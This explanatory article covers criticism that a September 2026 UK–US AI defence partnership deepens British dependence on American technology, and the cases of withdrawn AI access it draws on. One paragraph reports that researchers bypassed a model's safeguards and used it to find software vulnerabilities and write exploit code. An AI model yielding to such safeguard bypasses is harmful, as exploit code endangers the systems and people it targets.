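# Criticism that the September 2026 UK–US AI defence partnership deepens British dependence on American technology

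## What Britain and the United States announced in September 2026

On 22 September 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that the United Kingdom was developing an AI defence partnership with the United States. He said its purpose was to protect Britain's critical national infrastructure, which includes essential systems such as energy, water, transport and communications. Critics say such ties leave Britain more dependent on American technology and on a US government that may not always be willing to supply it.

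Concern about British dependence on American AI predates the announcement. A few companies in the United States and China do most of the world's advanced AI development. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American foreign-policy research institute, wrote in July, as Burnham took office, that it was unclear whether Britain would have access to the most powerful systems, and on what terms. The partnership gave critics a new case to argue over, but on the day of the announcement the British government described it in little more than three paragraphs of a press release, a quotation beneath them and one sentence of a speech.

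### The release and the speech

Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced "the launch of work" on a new "AI and Autonomy partnership" in a release from the Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026). Autonomy here refers to drones and other machines that can act without a person steering them. The release came out on the morning of Burnham's first appearance at the United Nations General Assembly in New York. He was also due to meet President Donald Trump for the first time that day, according to ABC News' *Andy Burnham seeks common ground with Trump at the UN* (2026).

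That evening Burnham told the Assembly that Britain was "developing a new AI defence partnership with the United States". He gave no further detail, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *'Rise to this moment'*, a report for the technology news site The Next Web.

Neither wording describes a finished agreement. Work on a partnership starts before the partnership exists, and a government that had just signed something would normally say so. But the release also quotes Burnham referring to "our new defence partnership", as if it already existed. Some of the coverage also implied that there was an agreement. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) referred to an "initial political agreement". "Launch of work" is more specific and probably more accurate.

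The partnership was also a small part of what Burnham said that day. The security passages of his speech (Burnham, 2026, *PM speech at UNGA*) dealt mainly with Russian disinformation, and in them he promised to strengthen European defence capabilities and meet Britain's NATO commitments. He wanted a single set of global principles and standards for AI, which Britain would pursue through its G20 presidency in 2027. Trump had told the same assembly a few hours earlier that the United States rejects any global scheme to control AI, Stan reported. The two governments therefore announced joint work on military AI on the same day that they publicly disagreed about how the world should govern the technology.

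### What the partnership is meant to protect

The Prime Minister's Office wrote that the work would help Britain protect critical national infrastructure "from sea lanes to air space" by detecting threats and deterring adversaries. The AI would be "developed on both sides of the Atlantic", and the work was meant to deliver "trusted, interoperable capabilities" faster. Interoperability means that different countries' systems can exchange information and work together. Business Quarter explained that, for allied forces, this can depend on data standards, secure communications and testing as much as on the AI models themselves.

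Critical national infrastructure covers far more than sea lanes and air space, the two examples in the release. The British government has long counted thirteen sectors: chemicals, civil nuclear, communications, defence, emergency services, energy, finance, food, government, health, space, transport and water. In 2024 ministers gave data centres the same status. Sea lanes and air space fit best under transport and defence, and armed forces already patrol them. Downing Street did not mention power stations, hospitals or waterworks.

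Nothing in the official text commits Britain to letting American AI run its electricity grid or water supply. The headline of *UK Ties Critical Infrastructure Defence More Closely to US AI Systems* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, goes further than the British wording, in which the technology comes from both countries. The announcement, as written, concerns AI systems that watch for threats, such as hostile submarines near the seabed. If one of these stopped working, Britain would have less warning of threats, whereas the failure of an AI system that balanced the grid might cause a power cut.

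The phrase "from sea lanes to air space" gives examples without setting a limit, so the work could extend further. The government has not said which of the thirteen sectors it might reach. Business Quarter suggested that AI could pick out unusual activity in sensor data, rank surveillance reports by urgency and coordinate autonomous machines. The magazine's suggestions are plausible, but they are not a list of projects.

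### The two bodies that will do the work

The Ministry of Defence's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, known as Taskforce RAID, is responsible for the British side of the work. Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer, launched it on 10 June 2026. It has £100 million from the government's Defence Investment Plan and reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces, according to its official page, *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)*. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) puts planned spending on the armed forces at £298 billion over four years, about three thousand times the taskforce's funding.

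The taskforce exists because the Ministry of Defence has been slow. Air Chief Marshal Sir Richard Knighton, the Chief of the Defence Staff, said at the launch that the forces' existing uses of AI were impressive but small and partly experimental. Knighton (2026), in *Chief of Defence Staff Speech at London Tech Week*, set the taskforce four problems:

- combining intelligence from many sources quickly and accurately
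- building a picture of the electromagnetic environment, meaning the radio, radar and other signals around a force
- automating the planning of operations, starting at the Permanent Joint Headquarters, which commands British operations overseas
- enabling swarms of drones controlled by AI

None of the four is specifically about protecting infrastructure, though all could contribute to it. The closest match is early work that Knighton described separately, in which the taskforce sped up the delivery of AI models that detect things underwater.

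The taskforce can also move faster than most of the ministry. It is exempt from standard financial and procedural controls, according to the launch release, *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* (2026), and Knighton said it could sign contracts and spend money without several layers of approval. This is a sensible answer to slowness, but it leaves fewer stages at which an official might ask what happens if a supplier withdraws. The government said the taskforce would work within strict policies and assurance processes, and promised an expert advisory group. British companies are also involved, with the engineering firm Rowden among the first and the software firm Arondite the most recent.

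American AI was already prominent in Knighton's thinking. His main example of what the technology can do in war was how American forces used Claude, a model made by the US company Anthropic, to plan their campaign in Iran. When he listed the West's strengths, he mentioned Google DeepMind, a British-founded laboratory in London that belongs to an American company.

The American partner is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) of the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department created the office in 2022 by merging several smaller data and AI units, to spread the use of data analysis and AI through the American forces. In mid-2025 the office awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which make frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The CDAO therefore already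 had experience of buying from the companies that critics fear Britain will rely on. Downing Street did not name any companies, however, so it is not known whether any of the four will supply the joint work.

Taskforce RAID is separate from another new body, the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), Burnham set up the AI Taskforce in July 2026 under Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, to improve public services and promote economic growth. Vallance reports to the Prime Minister, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads the taskforce's work. The taskforce directs the government's overall AI strategy, so its choices will affect how far Britain relies on foreign AI in general, but Downing Street did not give it a part in the American partnership.

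### AUKUS and the torpedo

Downing Street presented the partnership as a continuation of AUKUS, the security pact under which Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States are developing nuclear-powered submarines and other advanced military technology. In the same release, it announced that Britain and the United States had carried out an AUKUS trial in British waters the week before. They fired a heavyweight torpedo, developed jointly by the United States and Australia, from Excalibur, a 12-metre undersea drone made in Plymouth. Downing Street said neither Britain nor the United States had launched a heavyweight torpedo from an uncrewed undersea vessel before.

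The trial, which put one country's weapon aboard another country's vessel, is a fair example of the kind of cooperation both governments have in mind. However, it was not a product of the new partnership, and the release did not describe any AI in it.

AUKUS also has its own AI project. In *AUKUS*, a written parliamentary answer from June, the defence minister Luke Pollard (2026) described an agreement on "Resilient Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence Technologies", which is meant to help the three countries carry out complex operations with autonomous and AI systems they can trust. Britain and the United States were therefore working together on military AI well before September 2026. The government has said the new partnership will build on AUKUS, but it has not explained what the CDAO and Taskforce RAID will do together that the existing project does not.

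### What the governments have not published

The government had published no detailed timetable, spending commitment or list of projects for the partnership when Business Quarter reported on it on 23 September. The release also named no suppliers and gave no terms of access, which matter more to the question of dependence. Such terms would include who would own jointly built systems, where the data would be stored, and whether Britain could keep using a system if the United States left the partnership.

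Burnham reported to Parliament on his trip three weeks later. When he described his meeting with Trump, he mentioned Ukraine, the Middle East and the Falkland Islands but not the partnership (Burnham, 2026, *PM statement to the House of Commons*). By early December 2026, news coverage had not revealed any agreement text, contract or ministerial answer about the partnership. A written parliamentary answer or an American document could exist without having been noticed.

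Britain has handled two other AI partnerships differently, by publishing their texts. Burnham and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy signed the British and Ukrainian *Joint Declaration of Intent* (2026) in Kyiv in August. In November, the Cabinet Office published the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers defence, computing power, AI security and international governance. Both are statements of intent, so ministers can publish a text before a partnership is far advanced.

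The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as work with the CDAO being at an earlier stage or involving secrets left out of the other two documents. But it means that neither critics nor ministers can cite a clause to show whether the partnership makes Britain dependent or protects it. The argument has to rest on how the United States and its companies have treated access to AI elsewhere, and on what Britain could use instead of American technology.

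### Dependence, sovereignty and operational independence

Three terms run through the dispute, and people on both sides often blur them.

Dependence is reliance on a supplier or state whose withdrawal would cause serious harm before Britain could find a replacement. Buying from abroad does not always create dependence. Britain makes its own heavyweight torpedo, Spearfish, for its crewed submarines, so losing access to the American one would not leave the Royal Navy unarmed. Naval Technology (2025) reported that the Ministry of Defence had committed £400 million to sharing intelligence with the United States through Google's cloud computing platform. This is a more serious candidate, and it would be dependence if losing the platform would cause serious harm before the ministry could move the work elsewhere.

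AI sovereignty is a country's ability to control and shape the AI it relies on. It is a matter of degree and does not require making everything at home. Under a £2 million contract announced in December 2026, the British company Doubleword will give the government access to open-weight models running on infrastructure in Britain, according to the Cabinet Office. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run the model on their own computers. Even if a foreign company trained the model, it cannot switch off a copy running on a British machine.

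Operational independence, which is narrower still, is the ability to use a system without another state's permission, even if that state built or maintains it. The usual British example is Trident, the nuclear deterrent. Britain draws its missiles from a stock that the United States maintains, but the British government says that only the prime minister can authorise their use and that Washington has no veto. If the Americans stopped servicing the missiles, the force would keep working for some time and then deteriorate. An AI model that runs only on an American company's servers gives its user less independence than this, because the company can refuse the next request.

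## Who criticised the partnership, and what they said

Few people seem to have criticised the partnership by name in the ten weeks after Burnham announced it. The clearest criticism came on 14 October from Georgia Cole and Isabella Wilkinson in the American defence publication War on the Rocks, though even they expect Britain to keep relying on the United States. Most other warnings about British dependence predated the announcement or concerned military technology more broadly. The earliest apparent criticism is a headline from a Russian state news agency.

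### Sputnik and the other Russian outlets

Sputnik published its article at 09:12 GMT on 23 September, the morning after the speech. According to the headline, Britain was tying the defence of its infrastructure more closely to American AI systems. Nothing in the article supported this. It consisted of Burnham's sentence announcing the partnership and a summary of his plans for Britain's G20 presidency. Sputnik quoted no critic and gave no argument that British infrastructure would come to depend on American technology.

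Two other Russian state outlets reported the same lines of the speech under plainer headlines. The business news agency Prime (ПРАЙМ) published *Британия и США создают новое оборонное партнерство в сфере ИИ* (2026) ("Britain and the US are creating a new defence partnership in AI"), with almost the same text in Russian, about three hours before Sputnik's article. Prime and Sputnik belong to the same state media group, Rossiya Segodnya, so both articles probably came from the same agency copy. If so, Sputnik gave it a stronger headline for English readers.

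The third outlet was Vesti, the news site of the state broadcaster VGTRK. In *Бернэм*, Kolinichenko (Колиниченко, 2026) wrote that Britain and the United States would create an AI "alliance". The Washington Examiner, an American newspaper, also used the word in the headline of a report by Carter (2026), *British PM Burnham touts AI alliance with US*. Neither Prime nor Vesti suggested that Britain was becoming dependent.

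Sputnik's ownership matters because Burnham also accused Russia of manipulating information that evening. He told the Assembly that the Kremlin spends around £1.3 billion a year on it. He accused Russian agencies of using bots and fake websites, falsifying newspaper articles and forging the branding of 28 British organisations, including the BBC. He also said Britain had evidence that they tried to interfere in the 2019 general election. In response, he asked Britain's security chiefs to start work on a National Centre for Information Defence, which would detect, attribute and disrupt such attacks. Martin (2026) reports in *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation* that the Cabinet Office is leading the early work and that social media companies are helping to determine how the centre could operate.

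The next day, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that Burnham had told the world nothing new and was stoking anti-Russian sentiment, according to Reuters' *Kremlin says UK Burnham's decision to stir up anti-Russian sentiment* (2026). The Sputnik, Prime and Vesti articles on the partnership all left out the accusations against Russia.

Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, had an obvious reason to present Britain as losing control of its own defences. Burnham had just accused Moscow of spreading a story of British decline, and Sputnik's headline fits that story. There is no evidence that anyone ordered the headline for this purpose, and an editor may just have wanted a livelier one than Prime's.

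Sputnik's motive affects how far readers should trust claims that rest on its word alone. If it had claimed to know of a secret clause in the partnership, its ownership would have been a good reason for doubt. But people can investigate whether Britain depends on American AI without Sputnik's help, by examining who supplies the systems, where they run and how long it would take to replace them. Russia's interest in the answer does not change it. The headline also adds nothing to the case for the criticism, because Sputnik offered no evidence with it.

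### A Chinese military newspaper's assessment

China National Defence Daily (中国国防报), a newspaper of the Chinese armed forces, examined the partnership in much more detail and was less critical of it than one might expect. The Chinese news portal Sina republished its article, *英美拟构建AI防务伙伴关系* ("Britain and the US plan to build an AI defence partnership", 2026), on 12 October. The article describes AI as a new pillar (支点, literally "fulcrum") of the two countries' defence relationship, after nuclear deterrence and intelligence sharing. It predicts that the partnership will move the two countries from joint research towards putting AI into service quickly.

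The article lists several gains for Britain:

- It could use American technology, industry and testing facilities, which would cost less than building everything alone and would speed up delivery.
- British defence technology companies would have a chance to sell to the United States and other NATO countries.
- British forces would find it easier to work with American and NATO systems.

In the British view, as the author presents it, the United States would also gain. Britain is one of the few allies that already work closely with American forces on intelligence, nuclear weapons and cyber operations. It also has the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Embedding British AI in the American system would keep the two countries from duplicating research.

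A critic could use much of this as evidence of dependence. The more closely Britain fits its AI into an American system, the harder it may be to remove. The comparison with nuclear deterrence could also support the criticism, since Britain relies on the United States to maintain its Trident missiles. The author draws neither conclusion and treats close integration as a benefit.

On dependence, the article is closer to a defence of Britain than a criticism. China National Defence Daily said that London was not relying solely on Washington, and cited Britain's AI partnership with Ukraine in August and its talks with Canada in September about AI risks and defence cooperation. These are reasonable signs that Britain wants other partners, but weaker evidence that it could do without the American one, because the agreement with Ukraine is a statement of intent and the article does not report any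 agreement with Canada.

The author also sees a diplomatic purpose in the timing. Britain and the United States had recently quarrelled over the Middle East, the Chagos Islands, the Falklands and Northern Ireland, and the partnership gave them something to agree on. Disputes over online regulation and Britain's digital services tax, which had already affected the two countries' Technology Prosperity Deal of 2025, could still get in the way. If this account is right, Britain wanted the partnership partly to repair the alliance, and might therefore be reluctant to press for awkward terms. But the author cites no official who gave this as a reason.

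### Cole and Wilkinson in War on the Rocks

*The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) contains the fullest criticism. It begins with the military AI partnerships with Ukraine and the United States that Burnham announced in his first months as prime minister. The agreement with Ukraine made Britain the first foreign partner with access to the Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data.

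They call Britain's position "complicated" because it relies, and will continue to rely, on American technology and the American alliance. They write that this creates new risks, and report two worries among people in British politics. One is about a "kill switch", which in this debate usually means the power of a foreign supplier or government to stop a system working. A supplier can do this by refusing service, without any hidden device. The other is that Britain is deepening its dependence on an ally it cannot trust.

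The second worry is the closest match to the criticism that Britain's ties with the United States are making it more dependent, but Cole and Wilkinson attribute it only to "some British policymakers", without naming them or saying how many there are. Policymakers often speak to researchers on condition of anonymity, so the lack of names is no reason to disbelieve the report. However, it means that nobody can ask them what they meant, or whether they were thinking of the September partnership in particular. Cole and Wilkinson mention the worries soon after describing the partnership, but connect them to Britain's overall reliance on the United States.

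"Untrustworthy" could also cover several fears. An ally might cut off a system during a quarrel, threaten to do so to win a trade concession, or keep supplying the system but use its own AI in ways Britain would not accept. A guarantee of continued access would deal with the first fear and reduce the second, but do nothing about the third.

Much of the article's evidence concerns a different danger, that military AI may fail or kill the wrong people. Cole and Wilkinson accept that AI has helped armed forces in Ukraine and Iran analyse large amounts of data and make decisions faster, but they also point to civilian deaths. Human rights organisations have accused Israel of knowingly causing thousands of civilian deaths in Gaza, in part through an AI-assisted targeting system called Lavender. Israel denies the allegations. In July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian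 civilians, reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in Ukraine from such a weapon.

Their example from the Iran war is the most relevant to a partnership with the American defence department. An American strike hit a school, allegedly because it relied on out-of-date data. An AI algorithm reportedly identified the target, and the people overseeing it failed to catch the mistake. Cole and Wilkinson thus see a warning in the same war that Knighton had used as an example of what AI can do. If Britain builds systems jointly with the American forces, it may gain from their experience but also take on weaknesses in their data and checking.

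Cole and Wilkinson want the government to invest in safeguards, such as mandatory testing and openness about how the armed forces deploy AI, and to help shape international rules. They do not ask Britain to leave the partnership. Without such safeguards and rules, they argue, spending quickly on military AI could undermine the security it is meant to provide. By their figures, the Defence Investment Plan allocates more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030.

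These proposals would do more about unsafe AI than about dependence. Testing can show that a model mistakes a fishing boat for a warship, but a model can pass such tests and still stop working if its supplier withdraws. A test would help with dependence only if it included that case, perhaps by switching off the American service during an exercise and seeing what British forces could still do. Openness would help more with dependence, because Parliament could judge how exposed Britain was if the government published who supplies a joint system and on what terms. Some details would have to stay secret, but the government could show them to a committee of MPs in private.

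### Warnings about more than this partnership

Phil Tinline, a British writer, addresses the same fear of a kill switch in *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch* (Tinline, 2026), published in The World Today, the magazine of the London think tank Chatham House. He argues that the United States offers the most advanced defence technology, but to the detriment of British sovereignty. He thinks Britain can keep both its autonomy and the alliance by developing AI and other advanced technology of its own.

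Tinline's article is about defence technology in general and is not a response to the September 2026 announcement. Chatham House published it that month, but it is unclear whether it came out before or after the announcement. Tinline had probably written it before he could have known of the partnership, because the illustration's file name includes the date 9 September, almost two weeks before Burnham's speech.

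Tinline is more hopeful than Cole and Wilkinson about how much control Britain can keep. Their positions are compatible because Britain could develop some systems itself and rely on American ones for the rest. They would conflict if Tinline's plan required Britain to match the best American models, which would take far more money and computing power than developing a few specialised military systems.

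Similar warnings appeared in July, after the US government restricted access to Anthropic's models. Saran (2026), in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, argued that Britain could not rely on its allies and needed to fund its start-ups better and build more of the technology itself. A parliamentary committee warned the same week that foreign powers could cut off access to important technologies, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* (2026). Both warnings came more than two months before the announcement, so they are not criticism of the partnership, but they show that the worry had a specific cause and had reached Parliament before Burnham went to New York.

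The campaign group Action on Armed Violence raised a related concern on 26 October. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, Overton (2026) warned that Britain was adopting military AI quickly amid secrecy, weak safeguards and reliance on private contractors. His main worry is whether humans will remain in control of the technology. Giving more contracts to British companies might reduce dependence on the United States, but it would not resolve this worry, because a secretive British contractor could cause the same problem.

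### Parliament, the parties and ministers

By early December, no opposition party appears to have attacked the partnership by name, and no minister appears to have defended it against the charge of dependence. This is weak evidence that nobody did, because an MP may have raised the issue in a debate or committee hearing, or a party spokesperson may have given a newspaper a quotation that attracted little notice.

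Two Conservative MPs asked the Foreign Office about closely related subjects. On 12 October Stuart Anderson asked how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI. The minister Uma Kumaran replied eight days later, in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), that Britain had co-sponsored a United Nations resolution on the subject and was working with NATO allies on responsible use. She did not mention the partnership with the United States, but she had no particular need to, since Anderson had asked about regulation.

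David Reed came closer to the issue of dependence on 30 November, when he asked whether the Foreign Secretary had spoken to his American counterparts about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. He also asked about proposals to let the US government temporarily halt the development of advanced AI on safety grounds. Britain would not control either step, and both could affect the AI available to British users. Reed did not make that argument, and his question could equally have been about safety.

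Chris Elmore, the minister who answered on 3 December, did not say whether the two governments had discussed the pause. In UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), he wrote that Britain regularly talks to the United States about AI and that G7 foreign ministers had discussed its risks in November. He added that the AI Security Institute has strong relationships with the leading developers, including Anthropic, and tests the most capable models before release. These relationships are valuable, but testing a model does not give Britain a right to use it after release.

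The reaction may have been muted because MPs who wanted to object had no published text to quote, and because Burnham announced the partnership in a speech with more dramatic material for journalists to report. Reuters and the cybersecurity news site The Record, for example, both focused on his accusations against Russia.

Ministers have also not had to explain publicly how the partnership fits with their promises about AI sovereignty. The closest thing to a reply came in August, a month before the announcement, when the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called an agreement with Ukraine "AI sovereignty in practice" in the release *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle-winning technology* (2026). He meant that Britain would build its own capabilities, including systems to protect critical infrastructure at home, the same purpose that Burnham later gave for the American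 partnership.

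## How access to American AI could be withdrawn

In June 2026 a US government order, in force for 18 days, cut British users off from Anthropic's two most capable models. Withdrawn access is therefore the worry about dependence with the clearest precedent. But the order stopped only one of the several kinds of supply that a military AI system would rely on. Britain would notice the loss of some within minutes and of others only after years.

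### Where supply can stop

Six kinds of supply matter most. The timings are rough, because they depend on how engineers build a system and what the contract allows.

| What Britain relies on | Who can stop it | How soon Britain would feel it | What would still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model reached over the internet | The company that runs it, or the US government through an order to that company | At the next request | Everything that does not use the model |
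| A cloud account holding data and software | The cloud company, by choice or under a US order | Within minutes or days | Copies kept somewhere else |
| An export licence | The US government | At once for online services; at the next delivery for goods | Usually, equipment already in Britain |
| Software updates | The supplier, by choice or under a US order | Over weeks or months | The installed version, with growing security problems |
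| Maintenance | The contractor or the US armed forces | At the next serious fault or overhaul | Equipment that British staff can repair |
| Chips | The US government, the designer or the manufacturer | Over months or years, when Britain needs more | Chips already installed |

The US government can force a supplier to stop an export by withdrawing its licence or by newly requiring one. The Commerce Department controls exports of "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military uses. It can tell a company privately that a particular export now needs a licence, in what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. The department has sent these letters fairly regularly to stop chips and chipmaking equipment reaching particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. It does not publish the letters, so a British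 customer might first learn of one when a service stopped.

A company can also withdraw access on its own. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after the Guardian reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft acted under its own terms of service. A promise from Washington of continued access would not protect Britain against a similar decision, so Britain would need commitments from the suppliers as well.

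### The order of 12 June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was only for trusted organisations defending computer systems, through the Project Glasswing programme.

Three days later, at 5:21pm in Washington (10:21pm in London), Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. This included the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. Its older models kept working, so British users who could manage with one of those had a fallback.

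The US government did not publish the order, but an American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The fullest legal account comes from an American law firm, in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order was an is-informed letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who cited two legal grounds:

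- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the department to place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Under the export regulations, the department can require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Neither ground concerned Britain specifically, but the letter required a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, which Mayer Brown called unprecedented. In 2024, as part of AUKUS, the United States had stopped requiring licences for many military and dual-use items exported to Britain and Australia, so Britain had reason to expect better treatment than most countries. British users nevertheless got no exemption in June.

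The order may have gone beyond the department's powers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that using software remotely did not count as an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. A ruling in the customer's favour would make it harder to withdraw access this way again, but Congress could still grant the power by passing the bill.

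A security scare prompted the order. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that much weaker models could do the same, though it had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. Whether or not the government's fears were well founded, they concerned what any user might do with the model, and British users lost access without any dispute between London and Washington.

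### How Washington lifted the restrictions

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, exempting "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Anthropic said that the government had approved the model for a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A British company protecting a power station in Britain therefore could not use Mythos 5, although a British employee of one of these American organisations could.

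Lutnick withdrew the restrictions on both models on 30 June. He told Anthropic in a letter that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day. In return, DW reported, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them before they caused harm. Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to its most advanced models, as well as dedicated staff and computing power for joint research. There is no sign that Britain or any other foreign government took part in the agreement.

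The order lasted eighteen days, but nobody in Britain could have known on 12 June how long it would last. Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an entry in a database of trade restrictions, records that the US government did not announce the measure as temporary. A British official planning for the loss of a system would have had to plan for an outage lasting months.

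Foreigners still lacked equal access after the legal restriction ended. When Fable 5 returned, Mythos 5 was available only to American organisations, though Anthropic was working with the government to give access to more organisations at home and abroad. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported on 2 July that the administration was still blocking allies from the most powerful models. The European Union's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 in September, after months of talks. By then Anthropic had released its successor, Mythos 5.1.

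The US government also began restricting models without issuing orders. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) reported that by mid-July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

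An executive order of 2 June created a loose framework for these requests, under which companies can volunteer a powerful new model for a government security review of up to 30 days before launch. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the administration had finished the detailed framework but had not disclosed its contents, so British planners cannot read the rules that may decide when, or whether, they get a new model.

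### The AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute ran into the same kind of restriction in September. Leading companies voluntarily let the institute test their models, usually before release, which can give Britain early warning. In April, for example, the institute found that a preview version of Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

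Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the institute. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that this had never happened with a major model before, and that comparable American organisations had received access. British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist. The British government said the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had recently tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

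On 24 September, two days after Burnham announced the defence partnership, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute new models until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cybersecurity policy, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before sharing models with partners. Asked why, the official replied, "Because they're American companies", and said this was the policy for every new frontier model.

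This explanation is reasonable from an American point of view. If a new model can find weaknesses in government computers, the US government will want to fix its own first. But British computers may have the same weaknesses, and under this policy Britain would learn about them later. A policy covering every new model also seems inconsistent with the institute's early access to GPT-6 Astra, unless the Americans had already finished testing that model.

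The administration then reversed the request. On 11 October, less than three weeks after the request became public, the Telegraph reported that American developers could again share models with the institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The Telegraph's report is consistent with Chris Elmore's answer to Parliament in December about the institute's testing.

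Britain lost less in September than in June. The request held back early testing, and there is no evidence that it stopped any British service from working. However, the institute had no legal right to the models, and the White House did not need an export order to interrupt its access.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London policy organisation, called Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come". He argued that Washington increasingly regards its lead in AI as a security asset, so any British AI strategy that relies on the institute beyond the next two years is "unserious". The October reversal is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of his prediction, but two months is too short to disprove it.

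### The parliamentary warning of July 2026

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of MPs chaired by Dame Chi Onwurah of the Labour Party, warned that British scientists could lose access to AI "at a whim". The warning appeared in *Science diplomacy*, published on 7 July 2026, a week after Washington lifted the June order. The committee wanted the government to make sure that a foreign government could not cut Britain off from important technologies, including AI, quantum computing and space technology.

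The committee had begun its inquiry in April 2025, more than a year before the restrictions on Anthropic. Onwurah told the Commons that it held five public sessions and received more than 50 written submissions, according to the transcript in Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee* (2026). It looked most closely at health and life sciences, quantum technology, and space. AI was not one of these fields, so the June order was a late addition to a broader inquiry. Onwurah called the order "a watershed moment" and said it had proved that there was a kill switch, but she gave no example of British research that it had interrupted.

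The committee had good evidence for the risk itself, because one example was enough to show that an American order could remove access overnight. It had less evidence about how much a cut-off would harm British science. The word "whim" is also a little unfair to the US government, which gave a security reason and restored access to Fable 5 after reaching a settlement with Anthropic. A laboratory in Manchester would still have faced much the same practical problem, because it had no notice and nobody in Britain could overrule the decision.

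Researchers in Oxford had given MPs a similar message the day before the report came out, saying that Britain could not rely on continued access to the most advanced AI (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026). In November, the think tank IPPR went further in *Locked in*, which called it "a realistic possibility" that Britain's critical systems could be cut off.

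Ministers had resisted one of the committee's main requests, a clear statement of which technologies Britain needs to control. Keir Starmer, then the outgoing prime minister, had argued that publishing a list would reveal Britain's weaknesses to hostile states. The committee replied that secrecy probably hid little from Russia or China but left British technology companies "in the dark", Pinsent Masons' *Tech sovereignty* reported. The committee suggested ministers could share sensitive details in confidence with Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, according to Times Higher Education.

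### The pause in intelligence for Ukraine

The restrictions on Anthropic's models mostly affected civilians. The nearest recent military case is from March 2025, when the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine. President Trump had quarrelled publicly with President Zelenskyy in the Oval Office on 28 February. The United States paused military aid on 3 March, and two days later the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, confirmed that it had also paused intelligence sharing. The American satellite company Maxar said the US government had suspended Ukrainian accounts in a programme that supplied commercial satellite images. The United States resumed aid and intelligence sharing on 11 March, after Ukraine agreed to an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

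The pause shows how a military system can lose much of its value while its equipment still works. Ukraine could still fire its American rocket launchers, but it had less American information about where to aim. An AI system that relied on American satellite images would have the same weakness, even if the model ran in Britain.

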